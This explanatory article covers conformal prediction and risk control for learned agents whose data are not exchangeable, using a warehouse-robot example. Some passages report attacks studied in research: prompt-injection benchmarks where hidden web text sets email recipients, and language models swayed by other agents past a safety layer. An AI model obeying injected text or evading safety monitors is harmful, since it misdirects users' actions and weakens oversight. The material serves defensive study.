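# Distribution-free guarantees for learned agents when data are not exchangeable

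## What does a distribution-free guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound on the output of a predictive model. Where the model alone would give one answer (the parcel weighs 4 kg), conformal prediction gives a set of answers (between 3.6 and 4.4 kg) and a user-chosen limit, α, on how often such sets miss the truth. At α = 0.1, the sets should contain the truth at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call the bound distribution-free because it holds for every probability distribution within a broad class, without assuming a bell curve or any other specific formula. It also holds for any model, including a neural network, and for any number of data points. A related method, conformal risk control, bounds other kinds of error, such as the chance that a machine breaks a safety rule.

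The standard proofs assume that the data are exchangeable, which roughly means that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. This assumption often holds for a system that only predicts, but it usually fails for an agent, because the agent's actions help determine which cases it sees next.

Conformal prediction grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) dates its earliest forms to 1998 and 1999. It traces split conformal prediction, the version most common in practice, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Part of the idea goes back at least to 1941, when Samuel Wilks was working on tolerance regions, which are ranges that hold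 a stated share of a population. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) treats split conformal prediction as a conditional version of his method.

### Exchangeability

Data points are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Equivalently, for any collection of N values, all N! orderings are equally likely (Shafer and Vovk, 2008, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*).

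Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. Repeated flips of a coin secretly chosen from two with different biases are also exchangeable. Early heads make later heads more likely because they are evidence about which coin was chosen, but every ordering of the same results is equally likely. Daily temperatures from March to June are not exchangeable, because the warm days tend to come at the end.

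### From scores to a threshold

Take a warehouse robot that shares its aisles with people (an invented example, with invented distances). A trained model predicts where the nearest worker will be one second from now. The method needs a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly an outcome fits the prediction. Here the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position will do. Split conformal prediction then has four steps:

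1. Train the model on one batch of data and freeze it.
2. Collect n fresh encounters with known outcomes, the calibration data, and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new encounter, output every position whose score would be at most q.

For the robot, the output is a disc of radius q around the predicted position. With 99 calibration encounters and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest of the 99 distances. If q is 0.7 m, the robot treats everything within that distance of the predicted position as possibly occupied.

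The 90% comes from how the new encounter's score, still unknown, ranks alongside the 99 old ones. The encounters are exchangeable and the frozen model scores each one in the same way, so all 100 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the 90th smallest old score exactly when at most 89 old scores lie below it, which means its rank is 90 or less, and this has probability 90/100.

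If there are no ties and the threshold is finite, the coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the truth, is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain the same proof by imagining all 100 cases in a bag. To someone who sees the contents of the bag but not the order in which the cases came, each case is equally likely to have come last.

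Nothing in the argument concerns the quality of the model. With a terrible model the guarantee survives and the disc grows until it fills the aisle. What it does not survive is some innocent-looking reuse of the data. Suppose an engineer tries two models on the 99 calibration encounters, keeps the one with the smaller error, and calibrates it on those same encounters. The 90% no longer follows, because the choice favoured a model that happened to fit the old cases and took no account of the new one. (Angelopoulos and colleagues set this as an exercise in their textbook.)

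### Four readings of "90%"

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different promises. For the robot at α = 0.1 they are:

- Marginal: over fresh calibration samples and fresh encounters together, the disc misses the worker at most 10% of the time.
- Calibration-conditional: with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration sample yields a disc that misses in at most 10% of later encounters. Here δ is the chance that the bound itself fails.
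- Context-conditional: the disc misses at most 10% of the time in each individual context, such as this junction, in this light, with a worker carrying a ladder.
- Long-run: of all the successive predictions that one robot makes, at most 10% miss.

The rank argument proves only the marginal guarantee, which averages over possible calibration samples. A deployed robot uses one radius, computed from one calibration sample, so its coverage may be above or below 90%. How far from 90% can it be?

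Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let F(s) be the probability that a score is at most s. Once q is fixed, coverage on future encounters is F(q). Applying F to the 99 calibration scores gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the 90th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 90/100 = 0.90, variance 0.9 × 0.1/101, and standard deviation about 0.03.

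The tail matters more than the standard deviation. Under Beta(90, 10), about 46% of calibration samples leave the robot with less than 90% coverage, and about 6% leave it below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows that, in general, the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the frequency of bad calibration samples. That tail is worth computing exactly, because a simpler bound in the textbook, exp(−2nΔ²) for a shortfall of Δ, puts the chance of dropping below 85% at up to 61%, about ten times the true figure. More data helps, but slowly. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01.

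The calibration-conditional guarantee requires a larger radius. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that if m of the n calibration scores lie above the threshold, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most the binomial probability of m or fewer successes in n trials, each with success probability α. For 99 scores, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the robot must use the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th. That leaves four scores above the threshold and bounds the failure probability at 2.5%. The 94th would leave five and give a bound of 6.1%, which exceeds δ. Control engineers instead solve for the number of calibration runs needed to bound the violation probability at a chosen confidence, as in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026).

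All this requires independent draws, and exchangeability is not enough. If the whole population is 100 encounters in random order, the encounters are exchangeable and the marginal 90% holds. But any 99 of them determine the last one, so coverage given a calibration sample of 99 is either 0 or 1.

Long-run frequency is a separate matter. A robot that calibrates once carries one value of F(q) through every later encounter. If the draw gave 85%, its hit rate settles at 85%, however long it runs. Shafer and Vovk study an on-line setting in which each outcome joins the data before the next prediction. There the errors are independent of one another, so the law of large numbers applies and a 95% predictor is right about 95% of the time. (For data that shift arbitrarily, other methods bound the average error over time and promise nothing about any single prediction.)

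They also warn against treating the 95% as betting odds once the data are in. The 95% is the probability, before the data are seen, that the procedure will produce a set containing the true label. A valid 95% predictor that chooses between two labels will sometimes output neither. That empty set is certainly wrong, so nobody who has seen it should offer 19 to 1 odds that it contains the true label.

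### Can the promise hold in every context?

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Similarly, the robot's 90% guarantee could hold overall even if the disc nearly always misses at one blind corner.

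No method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage in every exact context when contexts vary continuously and the guarantee must hold for all distributions. Vovk proved a version of this, building on work by Lei and Wasserman. For any context x and outcome y, we can change the true distribution slightly so that a case is exactly (x, y) with probability ε. Under the changed distribution, x always comes with y, so a method that is valid in every context must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α. But with probability at least 1 − nε, a sample of n data points is unaffected by the change, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The method must therefore include y at x with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution too. Since y was arbitrary, each possible outcome is in the prediction set with at least that probability, and a prediction interval for a number has infinite length with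 probability at least 1 − α.

A method with this property returns such useless sets for every distribution with continuous contexts, however well-behaved.

Weakening the requirement slightly helps very little. Barber and colleagues considered requiring 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An ordinary method run at 99.5% coverage already meets this requirement, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of that group. They proved that no method that meets this requirement can give substantially shorter intervals.

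For a short, fixed list of contexts, the marginal guarantee can hold within each one. This requires sorting the calibration cases into groups chosen in advance and computing a separate threshold for each group. A finite threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 cases per group, which is 9 at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01. A robot with 20 types of junction would therefore need at least 1,980 encounters at α = 0.01, 99 of each type. For finer distinctions, the best available option is to measure how uneven coverage is, which *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses.

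### From coverage to risk

Missing the disc is a yes-or-no error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as some caution parameter λ rises. For the robot, λ could be the radius of the discs, and the loss the share of workers in view who end up outside theirs. Risk is the expected value of the loss. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

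(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The extra B stands in for the next case, at its worst. With yes-or-no losses the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

The proof uses exchangeability as before. If we knew all n + 1 losses, including the next one, we could choose the smallest λ that keeps their average at or below α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss in place of the unknown next one, so it never picks a smaller λ than this. Since a larger λ never raises the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α.

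With 99 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1, and α = 0.05, the total loss may be at most 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. If each loss is either 0 or 1, at most four cases may fail.

A small α requires many calibration cases. The total calibration loss plus the reserved loss of 1 must not exceed α(n + 1), so at α = 0.01 a setting can pass only with at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 there can be no failures. With fewer cases no setting passes, and the rule falls back on the most cautious λ, which must itself keep the loss within α. At α = 0.001 the minimum is 999 cases, again with no failures. The guarantee is still only an average over calibration samples. If the robot's radius is the largest of 99 independent scores, its expected miss rate is 1%, but in one calibration sample out of twenty the true rate is above 3%.

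In large samples, the rule keeps the average loss only slightly below the target α. In a test that marked polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987. The gap is larger in small samples. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, measured an average risk of 14.21% against a target of 15% with 50 calibration cases. Their refinement, which spreads the unused risk budget over the cases and stays valid for exchangeable data, raised the risk to 14.95% and shrank the prediction sets from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

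The standard rule assumes that more caution never raises the loss. When a loss breaks this assumption, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the assumption with a stability condition.

### How an agent breaks the assumption

Risk control suits agents because the loss can record whether a run violated a constraint. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. A trajectory is the full record of one run's observations, actions and outcomes, in order. A constraint violation is an event that the designers want to keep rare, such as the robot coming within half a metre of a person. If the loss is 1 for a trajectory that contains a violation and 0 for one that does not, the risk is the probability that a run contains a violation.

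*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes exchangeability as a distribution that stays the same across deployment environments and time. A deployed robot can violate this condition in at least five ways.

An agent's data may come from consecutive moments. Ninety-nine readings from one walk down an aisle concern the same worker with the same gait, and each reading resembles the ones next to it. Shuffling the readings would remove that resemblance, so their order matters and the rank argument fails. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), an adaptive method covered 1,423 of 1,500 steps in a single trajectory, or 94.9%. The paper presents this figure as a diagnostic of how well the method adapts, not as a conformal guarantee.

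The warehouse may also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, for example when a night shift starts or forklifts arrive. The same paper shows how much the loss of coverage can vary. At a 95% target, one conformal method covered 94.7% of cases when the new contexts lay among the old ones. Coverage was 91.0% for contexts below the range of the calibration data, 76.2% for contexts above it, and 19.4% when the model was of the wrong form.

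The robot also selects some of its own data. If early encounters make the route planner favour wide aisles, later encounters come mostly from wide aisles. Workers in any given aisle move as they did before, but the mix of aisles now depends on past data. This is feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes because of choices that depend on earlier data, while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the term "active setting" for problems in which an agent's actions influence the data it observes.

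Even installing the calibrated radius updates the robot's policy, as retraining would. The engineers recorded the 99 encounters while the robot drove without the 0.7 m margin. With the margin it swings wider, arrives later and meets people at other angles, so its new encounters come from a different process than the ones used to set the threshold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of controllers, where updating the safety margins changes the policies, which may change the distribution of future scores and so invalidate the guarantee.

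People also adapt to the robot, so workers who learn that it always gives way may start to cut in front of it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) analyses almost exactly this case, in which designers calibrate a controller against the motion of other agents, who then respond to the more cautious policy. The paper calls the result an endogenous distribution shift. A model that only makes predictions can also cause such a shift. If its output helps decide who receives medical care, it alters the health outcomes it is supposed to predict. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies what coverage is still possible once this feedback loop has settled.

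A reaction can even leave the inputs unchanged. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the researchers calibrated a safety layer on answers that language models gave alone. The layer was supposed to pass doubtful cases to a human. When the models then read other agents' answers to the same questions, their scores shifted towards the crowd. On items where this attack had flipped the answer, the safety layer committed to the attacker's choice 71% of the time for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model in the test, and 12% of the time for a predictor that pooled several models. Standard corrections for covariate shift don't help here, because they reweight the calibration cases to match a new mix of inputs, and the mix hasn't changed.

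## Can a whole run of an agent count as one data point?

The simplest way to restore exchangeability is to treat a whole run as one data point. Complete deliveries can be exchangeable even though readings from a single walk down an aisle are not. Suppose the engineers freeze the warehouse robot's policy, draw each task at random from the same pool, and start every run from the same conditions. The order of the runs then carries no information, so the rank argument works for whole runs just as it did for single encounters, no matter how the steps within a run depend on earlier ones.

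Dietterich and Hostetler (2022) used this idea for an autonomous system that follows a fixed policy. Before handing over a task, a human operator gets a band for the system's future behaviour, and the whole trajectory stays inside the band with probability at least 1 − α.

Counting each run as one data point reduces the sample size. Ninety-nine deliveries of 50 steps each contain 4,950 steps, but n is 99. Runs can also depend on one another, just as steps within a run do. If the 99 deliveries took place in three warehouses and the robot is going to a fourth, the runs in each building share its lighting, floor and staff, so the number of independent data points is closer to three.

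### Why guarantees for single steps do not add up

If each of a run's 50 steps has a 1% chance of failing, and the steps fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in the run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Without independence, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, if all 50 steps fail in the same runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one failure.

Multiplying the steps' success rates is safe only if each step's failure rate stays within its limit given that every earlier step succeeded (Li, 2026, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*). An ordinary conformal guarantee for a step does not establish this, because it averages over all runs, including those that had already gone wrong. Real steps are also not independent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined agents built on four language models, in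 runs of up to 50 steps, and found that errors were coupled across steps, which is unsurprising when each step builds on the agent's own earlier output.

The union bound requires no assumption about dependence between steps. It adds up their failure probabilities, so each of 50 steps is allowed a failure probability of α/50. At α = 0.1 that is 0.2% per step, and a finite threshold at that level requires at least 499 calibration runs.

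Giving each run a single score means that a 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration runs. For the robot, the score could be the largest distance during the run between the nearest worker's predicted and actual positions. The worker is within a radius q of the prediction at every step exactly when this maximum is at most q. Split conformal prediction on these maxima therefore gives a radius for a disc around each prediction, and the discs contain the worker throughout a new run with probability at least 90%. One weakness is that the hardest step to predict sets the radius for all the others. Dividing each step's distance by the typical error at that step, estimated from separate runs, lets the radius vary between steps and keeps the guarantee.

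*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the maximum to chains of language-processing models. In a three-stage chain that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and classifies them, separate 90% thresholds held at all three stages for 86.5% of texts. The union bound raised this to 93.4% and the maximum to 96.4%. At α = 0.2, the maximum missed its 80% target, covering 76.6% of texts. These figures illustrate how thresholds combine but don't measure correctness, because each score is computed from a stage's confidence in its own top choice, without using the true answer. A "covered" text is therefore one on which every stage was confident enough.

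Calibrating on the maximum requires scores from every stage on the same runs, which a company that buys its stages from different vendors may not have. Li studied this case in a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. When the audit of complete runs was large enough, it gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound. A certificate combining separate stage records with a limit on their overlap was 0.6% tighter on average.

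### Counting failures

Sometimes there is no threshold to set. The policy is finished and the engineers want to know how often it fails. Each run then gives a yes or a no, and the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is all they need. After k failures in n independent runs, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. With no failures this means (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

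p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 299 runs without a failure and δ = 0.05, p is just under 1%. One failure among the 299 raises p to about 1.6%, and the engineers would then need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a failure.

Conformal risk control needs only 99 clean runs for a 1% risk, a third as many, but its marginal guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration datasets. In the robot experiments in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), the conformal failure predictors met their bound on average, but many individual predictors, each calibrated on its own dataset, did not.

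The binomial bound also assumes that the engineers fixed the number of runs in advance and did not use those runs to choose the policy. Suppose they test ten policies 299 times each, and each policy has a true failure rate of 1%. There is about a 40% chance that at least one policy never fails in testing, so reporting its record as a 95% bound would be a serious mistake.

### Warning before a failure

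If a policy fails too often to run alone, designers can add a monitor that calls for help before a failure. Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add one to a trained policy in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*. They let the user choose a limit α and how far ahead the warning must come, and prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below α. The proof holds for any policy, as long as the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

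Acting on a warning does not invalidate the calibration, because until the first warning the robot behaves exactly as it did in the calibration runs, and a run with no warning is not changed. The guarantee does not cover what happens after a human or a backup controller takes over.

A monitor that always raises an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee, so a useful monitor must also have a low false alarm rate. Katz and colleagues train the monitor to keep this rate low. In problems small enough for them to compute the lowest achievable rate, the monitor came close to it. They also tested the training method on simulated walking humanoids and on quadcopters avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, they saw "relatively graceful degradation" of the unpreempted failure rate. This is encouraging, but it covers only the changes they tried and doesn't limit how much that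 rate could rise under other changes.

A monitor's guarantee depends on which runs set its threshold, so "95%" can describe a limit on missed failures for one monitor and a limit on false alarms for another. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe situations that pass without an alert to α, using as few as 1/α examples of unsafe situations. At α = 0.05, that is 20 examples. If one run in a hundred turns unsafe, collecting them takes about 2,000 runs, which is far easier in the simulator that the method uses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates on successful runs instead. It limits the chance that a successful run ever sets off the alarm, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

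### Runs that search, call tools and answer

In a typical run, an agent built on a language model looks things up, calls tools such as a calculator or a payment system, and then answers or acts. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to the whole run.

While the agent works, each step j receives a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, for example one minus the confidence that a retrieved document supports the question. The scores combine into

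S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

which is high as soon as any one step looks bad. If S is at most a threshold λ, the system accepts the run. Otherwise it abstains, searches again or calls a human. An audit of the calibration runs then gives each a failure label Y, which is 1 if any step clearly failed. The loss is Y for an accepted run and 0 for the rest. The method sets λ by the risk-control rule from the previous section, except that a larger λ now means less caution, so it picks the largest λ that passes. If complete runs are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next run is at most α, up to a small error from searching a finite list of thresholds. The formula for S looks as if it assumed independent steps, but the guarantee does not depend on that, because S serves only to rank the runs.

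Why not just check the answer? Let A be 1 if the system accepts a run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. Opoku and Banahene split the risk of the whole run into two parts:

E[A × (failure anywhere)] = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U].

A check on final answers controls the first part. The second part consists of runs that went wrong on the way but still ended in an acceptable answer, as when an agent opens the wrong customer's file and finds the same balance in it. Whether such a run should count as a failure depends on the job. The mistake hardly matters for a trivia question, but it matters if the agent also emailed the wrong customer.

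In the test closest to a working agent, a program retrieved passages from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset, called a counting tool when needed, and answered. Halfway through, retrieval became harder and more tasks needed the tool. The target α was 0.08. After the change, the risk was 0.355 with calibration on final answers alone, 0.229 with a fixed threshold on the whole-run score, and 0.055 with the full method, which adapts to drift. The exact theorem covers the fixed threshold, whose risk was almost three times the target once the runs were no longer exchangeable. The fixed threshold did well in the gentler tests. In another SQuAD experiment, its risk after a shift was close to zero, against 0.317 for calibration on final answers alone.

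The drift extension gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. Uneven weights w leave fewer effective data points, n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw². To allow for this, the method must bring the weighted loss down to α − ε, where

ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2 n_eff))

and m is the number of candidate thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is then at most α + L × W. Here W is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current ones, and L is an assumed limit on how fast risk can change with that distance.

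Users must estimate both L and W, and Opoku and Banahene call the result approximate. With realistic numbers it is also weak. In a separate audit, the estimated L × W and ε together had a median of 0.675, more than eight times the target. In the SQuAD agent test, n_eff was about 321. At δ = 0.05, four candidate thresholds are then enough to push ε above 0.08, so even a system that refused every run could not get its loss down to α − ε. The 0.055 is a good measurement, but the drift theorem does not guarantee it. (Other bounds under drift make different assumptions, and some are much tighter.)

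The method also runs an alarm during deployment. While the risk is acceptable, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most δ, which again limits false alarms but not missed ones.

Calibrating the whole system also makes sense when several models work together. In *From Debate to Decision*, Han, Qiu and colleagues study language models that debate a question. If the debate stops when the models agree, the group can confidently settle on a wrong answer. The paper's method pools the models' stated probabilities and calibrates the pooled output rather than each model separately.

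A whole action can be too coarse a unit, however. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks at the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient, body and attachments of an email. Hidden text on a web page may legitimately influence the body of an email but should never set the recipient. About 12% of fields in the paper's data were targets, such as recipients or payment accounts, so an average violation rate of 1% over all fields could mean a rate of about 8% for targets if every violation were in a target. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a controller with a 10% budget kept the overall rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

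Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field. At a 1% budget for targets, violations fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, but useful work also fell, to between 9.4% and 14.9%. It fell this far even though the test used a score with access to the attacker's text, which a deployed system would not have. Each split had at most 22 calibration fields for passwords and other credentials, too few for a 1% guarantee. Rahman and colleagues also point out that fields of the same type within an episode may be correlated, so counting each as a data point can overstate the sample size. Using one field per episode would be safer, but they don't do this for their main results.

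### Several attempts and one success

Another way to get a reliable result from an unreliable agent is to let it try more than once. In *Conf-Gen*, Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out how many attempts suffice and tested the idea on WebVoyager, a set of tasks such as finding a research paper or reserving a hotel on real websites.

The agent makes independent attempts at a task. After each attempt, a language model estimates its progress as a percentage, and the process stops once the highest estimate so far exceeds a threshold λ. Calibration sets λ to the smallest value for which enough calibration tasks have at least one success among the attempts kept. For a new task exchangeable with the calibration tasks, the kept attempts then include a success with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not require the steps within an attempt, or the attempts at one task, to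 be exchangeable.

A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. With fewer than two attempts on average, the guaranteed rate was above 65%, and with more attempts it rose to nearly 80%. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every try at every task, two tries would give 84%. The slower rise suggests that the agent fails some tasks every time, or that the process sometimes stops after a failure that looked like a success.

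The 80% guarantee applies to the set of attempts and does not identify which one worked. It would be of little use to someone whose agent had booked three wrong hotels before the right one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user pick a plan, but the outcome then depends on the user's judgement.

A language model also decided what counted as success, so the guarantee is that the set contains an attempt the judge would call a success. WebVoyager tested this judge thoroughly, according to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, but repeated attempts give any judge more chances to err. If a task is beyond the agent and the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, independently, the chance that it passes at least one of four attempts is 18.5%.

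### Whose failures, and out of how many runs?

The same difficulty affects every method in this section, because each takes its labels as given. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges this explicitly. A person watches videos of a quadcopter and marks where it became unsafe, and the resulting warning system has a guaranteed miss rate relative to that person's preferences. The guarantee doesn't cover any type of danger the person overlooks. Opoku and Banahene warn that, with a poor risk score, their method "will faithfully control the wrong quantity".

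When some labels are wrong, the true risk is at most α plus the probability that the system accepts a failed run that was labelled a success. If 20% of runs fail and the labeller misses 5% of those failures, that probability can be as large as 1%. For a target of α = 0.01, the labelling errors alone could double the risk. Checking a random sample of labels more carefully and applying the binomial bound to the errors found would give an upper limit on this probability. None of the language-model experiments above includes such a correction.

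Abstention raises a different problem. ToolChain-CRC counts runs that the system accepted and that failed, as a share of all runs. In the SQuAD agent test this share was 5.5%, but the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. A user who sees only accepted answers would experience a failure rate of 40%, with a risk target of 8% officially met. Calibration on final answers alone was worse still, with about 81% of accepted runs failing. (The test was severe: after the change, retrieval failed in 91% of tasks.)

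The share of all runs that are accepted and fail is still the right measure when every failure does the same harm and refusals do little, because it then tracks the total harm. It is also convenient in a cascade, where a small model answers some queries and passes the rest to a larger one. Each query is accepted at one stage at most, so the shares from each stage sum to the total. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) criticises earlier guarantees for not measuring each stage's contribution to this total. But someone who wants to rely on accepted answers needs the failure rate among those answers. To bound that rate, the engineers can freeze the threshold, collect 299 accepted runs and apply the binomial bound. If the system accepts 13.6% of runs, that takes about 2,200 runs in total.

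For a physical agent, refusing to act may itself be a failure, even if it keeps the collision rate low. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that blocks any action that is unsafe in at least one of the states the agent might be in. Raising the coverage made the sets of possible states larger. The agent then entered the failure state less often, but it got stuck more often because it had no safe action left. Longer missions succeeded less often because both problems had more time to occur.

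Finally, the next run must come from the same process as the old ones. Benchmark tasks are selected differently from the tasks customers bring, and attackers deliberately choose unusual ones. An agent that keeps its memory between tasks also breaks the assumption, because its hundredth run depends on the first 99. The process can also change if outside tools change without notice. In Li's experiments, when thresholds set on one dataset's network traffic were applied to another's, the prediction sets missed the true label in 100% of cases, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, which would have alerted an operator.

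Model updates are harder to avoid. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* tracked 50 agents hourly and forecast their quality scores. After a new release, its adaptive intervals widened by 35% before narrowing again. Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only under exchangeability or after recalibration. By that standard, a team that updates its agent every week needs 299 new runs a week, all without a failure, to bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence, unless it can show how the new policy relates to the old one.

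## How much of the guarantee is lost when conditions change, and can the loss be detected?

Recalibrating after every change is safe but takes a lot of work, and many changes are small. If the warehouse's night shift walks slightly faster than the day shift, a radius set using day-shift data should still contain most night workers, though fewer than promised. The coverage gap is the amount by which actual coverage falls below the promised level. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound on this gap that holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not.

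### Swapping one case at a time

The limit uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two distributions are 0.05 apart, an event with a 10% probability under one has a probability between 5% and 15% under the other. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when a single observation is enough to tell which distribution produced it.

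Let Z be the whole sequence of data, with n calibration cases followed by the new case. Let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and the i-th calibration case trade places. For exchangeable data, Z and Zⁱ have the same distribution. Otherwise the distance between them, d(Z, Zⁱ), measures how visible that one trade would be. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the bound is

coverage gap ≤ (d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zⁿ)) / (n + 1).

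The proof adapts the rank argument. A case is "strange" if its score is larger than the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as before. At most a fraction α of the cases in any list can be strange, so a case at a randomly chosen position is strange with probability at most α. The prediction set misses exactly when the case in the last position is strange.

Swapping the last case of Z with the i-th gives Zⁱ. The last case is strange in Z exactly when the i-th case is strange in Zⁱ, because the swap moves cases without changing the contents of the list. The probability of any event differs between Z and Zⁱ by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that the i-th case of Z is strange, plus d(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging over all n + 1 positions bounds the probability of a miss by α plus the average distance.

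The average can also be a weighted one. Give each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. The threshold is then the smallest score q such that cases with scores up to q hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, with the new case counted as if its score were infinite. The bound becomes

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙd(Z, Zⁿ)) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

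Low weights on cases that differ a lot from the new one keep the coverage gap small. The engineers must choose the weights without looking at the data. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

Data can be far from exchangeable even when swapping any two points is hard to detect. Suppose workers turn left in 51% of odd-numbered encounters and 49% of even-numbered ones. A long enough record will almost certainly reveal the pattern, so its distance from any exchangeable sequence is close to 1. But swapping two encounters barely changes the distribution, so the bound limits the gap to 0.04.

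### A drifting warehouse

When the cases are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, because swapping the two cases puts each in the other's position. This bound makes it possible to quantify gradual drift.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 independent encounters, and the distance between the distributions of an old encounter and the new one grows by 0.0001 with each step of age. The distance for the oldest encounter is 0.1, which could mean, for example, that the share of workers carrying a ladder has risen from 20% to 30%. With equal weights, the average age counted in the bound is 500 steps, so the gap can be up to 2 × 0.0001 × 500 = 0.10, and a 90% guarantee falls to 80%.

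Weights that shrink with age reduce the gap but leave less usable data. The new case's share of the weight is assigned to an infinite score, so the threshold is infinite whenever that share is larger than α.

| Weight of a case k steps old | Largest possible gap | Smallest α with a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 0.999^k | 0.084 | 0.0016 |
| 0.99^k | 0.020 | just over 0.01 |
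| 0.9^k | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With weights of 0.99^k, the robot's coverage is guaranteed to be at least 88% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 or below, it gets no finite disc, and collecting more old data doesn't help because very old cases have almost no weight.

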